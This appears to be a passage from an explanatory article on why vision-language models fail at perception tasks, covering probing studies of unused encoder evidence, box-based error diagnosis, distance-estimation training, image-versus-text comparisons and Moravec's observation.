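|---|---|---|---|
| Find the same point in two photographs of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Find the matching part of a similar object | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Find the part with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Say which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match an art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Pick out the different object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

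On two tasks, the full model did worse with the picture than without it. Its pattern of A, B, C and D choices was also similar either way, which suggests that its answers mostly reflected the language model's biases.

The researchers then looked for the point of failure. On the tasks they traced through the network, the visual information remained largely intact through the connector and most of the language model's layers. Adding trainable vectors to the prompt improved results only slightly. They also separately trained the encoder, the connector and the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model produced the largest improvement on most tasks.

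This is good evidence that these models did not use all the usable detail they had, but the comparison favours the encoder. The researchers chose a suitable calculation for each task and, for depth, trained a separate model on labelled distances to read the encoder's output, while the full model had to infer the task from a question. The language model was also small and dated from 2023. Fu and colleagues saw the same pattern in three widely used open models, though not in the strongest commercial ones.

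The encoders also have limits. CLIP scored 53.2% on the first task in the table, 29 points below DINOv2. This fits Tong and colleagues' finding that CLIP can give visibly different pictures almost the same vector.

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many errors each cause accounts for. The researchers asked two 7-billion-parameter models about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 images. They then used a probe that turns each image vector into a ranking of words and checks whether the right word, such as "red", ranks above the alternatives. The probe found the necessary evidence in the image vectors for 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

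A probe can be wrong, so they also calculated a lower bound. They made the evidence harder to see, for example by blurring the object, and measured how often the probe then found nothing. If $m$ is the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence in the original image, and $m_-$ is the share after blurring, then

$$\text{share encoded but unused} \ge 1 - \frac{m}{m_-}$$

For Qwen, $m$ is 0.30, and the bound would be the published 61% if $m_-$ were 0.77. The bound for LLaVA is 77.5%. Both bounds depend on an assumption about how the probe behaves on blurred images. Colour and material are easier to encode than exact positions or counts.

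Interventions support the same conclusion. Veikherman and colleagues increased the model's attention to the object, which corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) improved accuracy in four model families, without any training, by highlighting the regions that a model's deeper layers already attended to.

Other results complicate the view that the encoder captures visual information well and the language model fails to use it. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) weakened the visual vectors and found that the language model could largely make up for it. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information useful for outlining objects builds up through the first two-thirds of the language model and then drops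 steeply, so the language model does some visual processing itself. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cautions that a probe can learn to solve a task itself, so its accuracy may overstate what the model had computed.

### The November 2026 diagnosis

A newer study, *See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It diagnosed errors without examining the model's internals. To test seeing, the study asked the model to draw a box around every instance of the object in question. To test thinking, it replaced the picture with a written description. To test use, it showed the model two versions of a picture and checked whether the answer changed when its boxes changed.

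One study tested Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, each with 8 billion parameters, on three sets of perception questions. Between 72% and 100% of each model's wrong answers came from failing to see the evidence in the image, and the rest came from failing to use evidence the model had seen. Veikherman and colleagues had attributed most errors to unused evidence.

The two studies define seeing differently. One probes the model's internal vectors, while the other requires the language model to output a box. If an encoder records a small object but the language model cannot point to it, the evidence counts as present under the probe but unseen under the box test. Boxes can also miss real perception. InternVL answered 53% of questions about small objects correctly, compared with 35% without the picture, yet it drew a correct box for only 0.5% of them.

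On the questions about small objects, giving Qwen up to ten times as many image tokens raised its score from 59% to 83%, while written reasoning had no effect. On geometry problems, reasoning raised its score from 54% to 73%, while extra image tokens added only two points. Some visual errors therefore come from giving the model too coarse an image, rather than from a permanent limit of the encoder or a failure to use its output.

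More detail is not always better, however. *SemVink* (2025) tested models on pictures with hidden content that people notice when they step back. The models found the content when the image was small enough for it to cover 6 to 10 tokens, but missed it when it covered 666 tokens.

Models sometimes answer from memory instead of from the picture. One of Ding and colleagues' datasets shows familiar things with a change, such as a pig with an extra leg. Qwen gave the usual count 17% of the time without a picture and 76% of the time with the edited picture, so recognising the animal seems to have prompted a remembered answer. Putting the model's own boxes before the question raised its accuracy from 8% to 30%. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found a similar pattern with visual illusions, where many models kept their answer after the researchers altered the picture enough to make that answer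 wrong.

### Training models to judge distance

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. LeCun notes that a computer can run code or check a proof, while most other outputs need a human judge. Companies also pay for code. According to the training explanation, vision lagged because it received less training effort, so perception should improve quickly once someone works on it.

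*DepthLM* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models judge distance by marking a point in a photograph with an arrow and asking how many metres away it was. An answer counted as correct if it was within 25% of the distance measured by sensors. GPT-5 got 37% right, while always answering "2 metres" would get 19%. Training raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL from 11% to 82% without changing its architecture.

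Much of the problem came from how the researchers posed the question. Even after training, models had trouble finding a point from its coordinates, and marking it with an arrow worked better. Models also could not tell a distant object from a nearby one that looked smaller because of a wider lens. The researchers therefore resized every photograph as if one camera had taken them all, which doubled the accuracy in their comparison. One labelled point in each of 16 million images was then enough to reach 80% accuracy, and a greater variety of images helped more than extra labels per image.

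The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, with a reward that fell as the error in metres grew. It worked about as well as ordinary training on the same number of examples, but took 8 to 16 times as long. The trained model wrote nearly the same sentence of reasoning for every picture, so the improvement probably didn't come from the reasoning. The experiment shows that a perceptual skill can have a checkable reward, at least where a sensor supplies the answer.

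The gain did not carry over to other questions. *Unlocking Dense Metric Depth Estimation in VLMs* (Yu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DepthLM answered every question it was asked with a distance. The paper's own model, DepthVLM, avoids this by adding a small network that outputs a distance for every pixel, while the rest of the model still answers in text.

| Test | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | After distance training |
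|---|---|---|
| Distance within 25% | 17.2% | 87.6% |
| BLINK (simple visual tasks) | 65.0% | 64.8% |
| CountBench (counting) | 98.3% | 98.2% |
| OCRBench (reading text, out of 1,000) | 833 | 862 |

The training slightly improved the model's ability to read text but left its other visual abilities about the same, even though one of the tests, BLINK, includes questions about which of two points is closer. Yu and colleagues say that reasoning about three-dimensional scenes improved, but give only examples as evidence. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter version in one stage instead of two, its BLINK score fell from 63.8% to 57.8%, so careless training on one visual skill can damage others.

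In another experiment, they froze the 4-billion-parameter model and trained only the added network. The network judged about 75% of distances correctly across four datasets, while the original model's text answers were right about 8% of the time. The frozen model's vectors contained enough information to estimate distance, but the language model had never learned to express it in text.

The experiment also supports a version of the data explanation. Captions seldom give distances in metres, so training a model only to produce text does little to teach it to estimate them. Estimating distance is an unusual skill, though, and people are not very accurate at it either. Neither study tested people on the same photographs as the models.

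Commercial models show what larger efforts may achieve. OpenAI credits part of GPT-6 Astra's progress to targeted training for professional work, and the model is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding buttons on a screen. Its score for transcribing sheet music rose from 0.19 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect copy. Few customers need string quartets transcribed, so commercial demand probably doesn't explain that jump. OpenAI has not published enough about the training to show whether the gains came from targeted practice or a general improvement in vision.

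### The same problem as text and as an image

Text and vision tests differ in difficulty, but posing the same problem in both formats makes their scores easier to compare. Ding and colleagues did this with the edited pictures. When a sentence stated the number of legs, both models answered at least 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to use the picture, they scored between 4% and 11%, depending on the settings. The two tasks were not equally hard, because the sentence already gave the count, but the gap shows that the models had trouble getting the count from the picture.

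On geometry problems, the format made little difference to scores. Using written reasoning, Qwen scored 75.9% when the problem was given only as text and 72.5% when most of the information was in the figure. InternVL scored 71.1% and 66.5%. Most of the remaining errors were apparently in the mathematics.

Models can also do better with an image than with the equivalent text, as Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral do on the artificial tasks examined in *A failure of Imagination* (2026). The researchers needed such tasks for their study, so their results don't show that this pattern is common.

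The ARC-AGI puzzles are the best-known problems that can be presented as either images or text. People see a few pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. Developers call this visual reasoning but usually give language models the grids as text, with a digit for each colour. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.0% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI changed two software settings for the newer model. If the models received the puzzles as text, the scores are evidence of reasoning but not of visual perception.

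The ARC-AGI scores are also evidence about the measurement explanation, because the puzzles were chosen to be solvable by people without special knowledge. SimpleBench, a set of text questions about everyday situations, follows the same principle. When it came out in 2024, ordinary people outscored every model tested, much as they did on that year's perception tests. At that time, questions chosen to be easy for people exposed weaknesses in text as well as in vision. The ARC-AGI scores suggest that the best models have since overcome much of the weakness in text, while the weakness in vision remains.

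The choice of tests therefore explains part of the contrast between superhuman exam scores and poor perception scores, since few people could pass the exams, but it does not explain why a model can answer a question about a pig's legs from a sentence and not from a picture.

### Moravec's observation

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers play draughts or pass intelligence tests at an adult level than to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Seeing feels effortless because people are unaware of the work their brains do.

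How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Science-fiction writers once used symbolic integration, a kind of calculus problem, to show a robot's intelligence. It is hard for people but, according to LeCun, "not that hard computationally".

Moravec's observation also weakens LeCun's comparison with the four-year-old. A child is born with a visual system that evolution has shaped, so the bytes that reach the optic nerve after birth are only part of the information the child uses to see. A model that starts from random parameters might need far more data than the child receives.

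The observation has a mixed record as a forecast. It fits the way errors in counting and direction have persisted. But recognising objects is also an ancient skill, and image classifiers matched a trained person at it in 2015, years before language models passed their first broad human baselines. The observation also does not predict how long a weakness will last. GPT-6 Astra, for example, traces lines far better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

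### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations are compatible. Evolution could explain why people find perception easy, and missing descriptions could explain why models find it hard. A language model that learns mainly from text with few visual details would also have little practice in using an encoder's output. The explanations conflict mainly over which component causes a particular error, and the answer depends on the encoder, the image size and the question.

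The evidence is most direct for ignored detail and training effort, because in both cases researchers changed something and scores rose. It is less direct for missing data, because the distance experiments added labels and practice at the same time. A cleaner test would train two copies of a model on the same images for the same amount of training, but include descriptions of the fine detail for only one. No comparable experiment supports Moravec's evolutionary account.

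Nearly all the probing was done on open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Outside researchers cannot examine GPT-6 Astra's internal vectors. Guo and colleagues attributed about half of the failures on Humanity's Sixth Sense to perception, but they could study only the models' answers. Nobody outside the companies therefore knows whether the best models still fail to use detail that their encoders keep.
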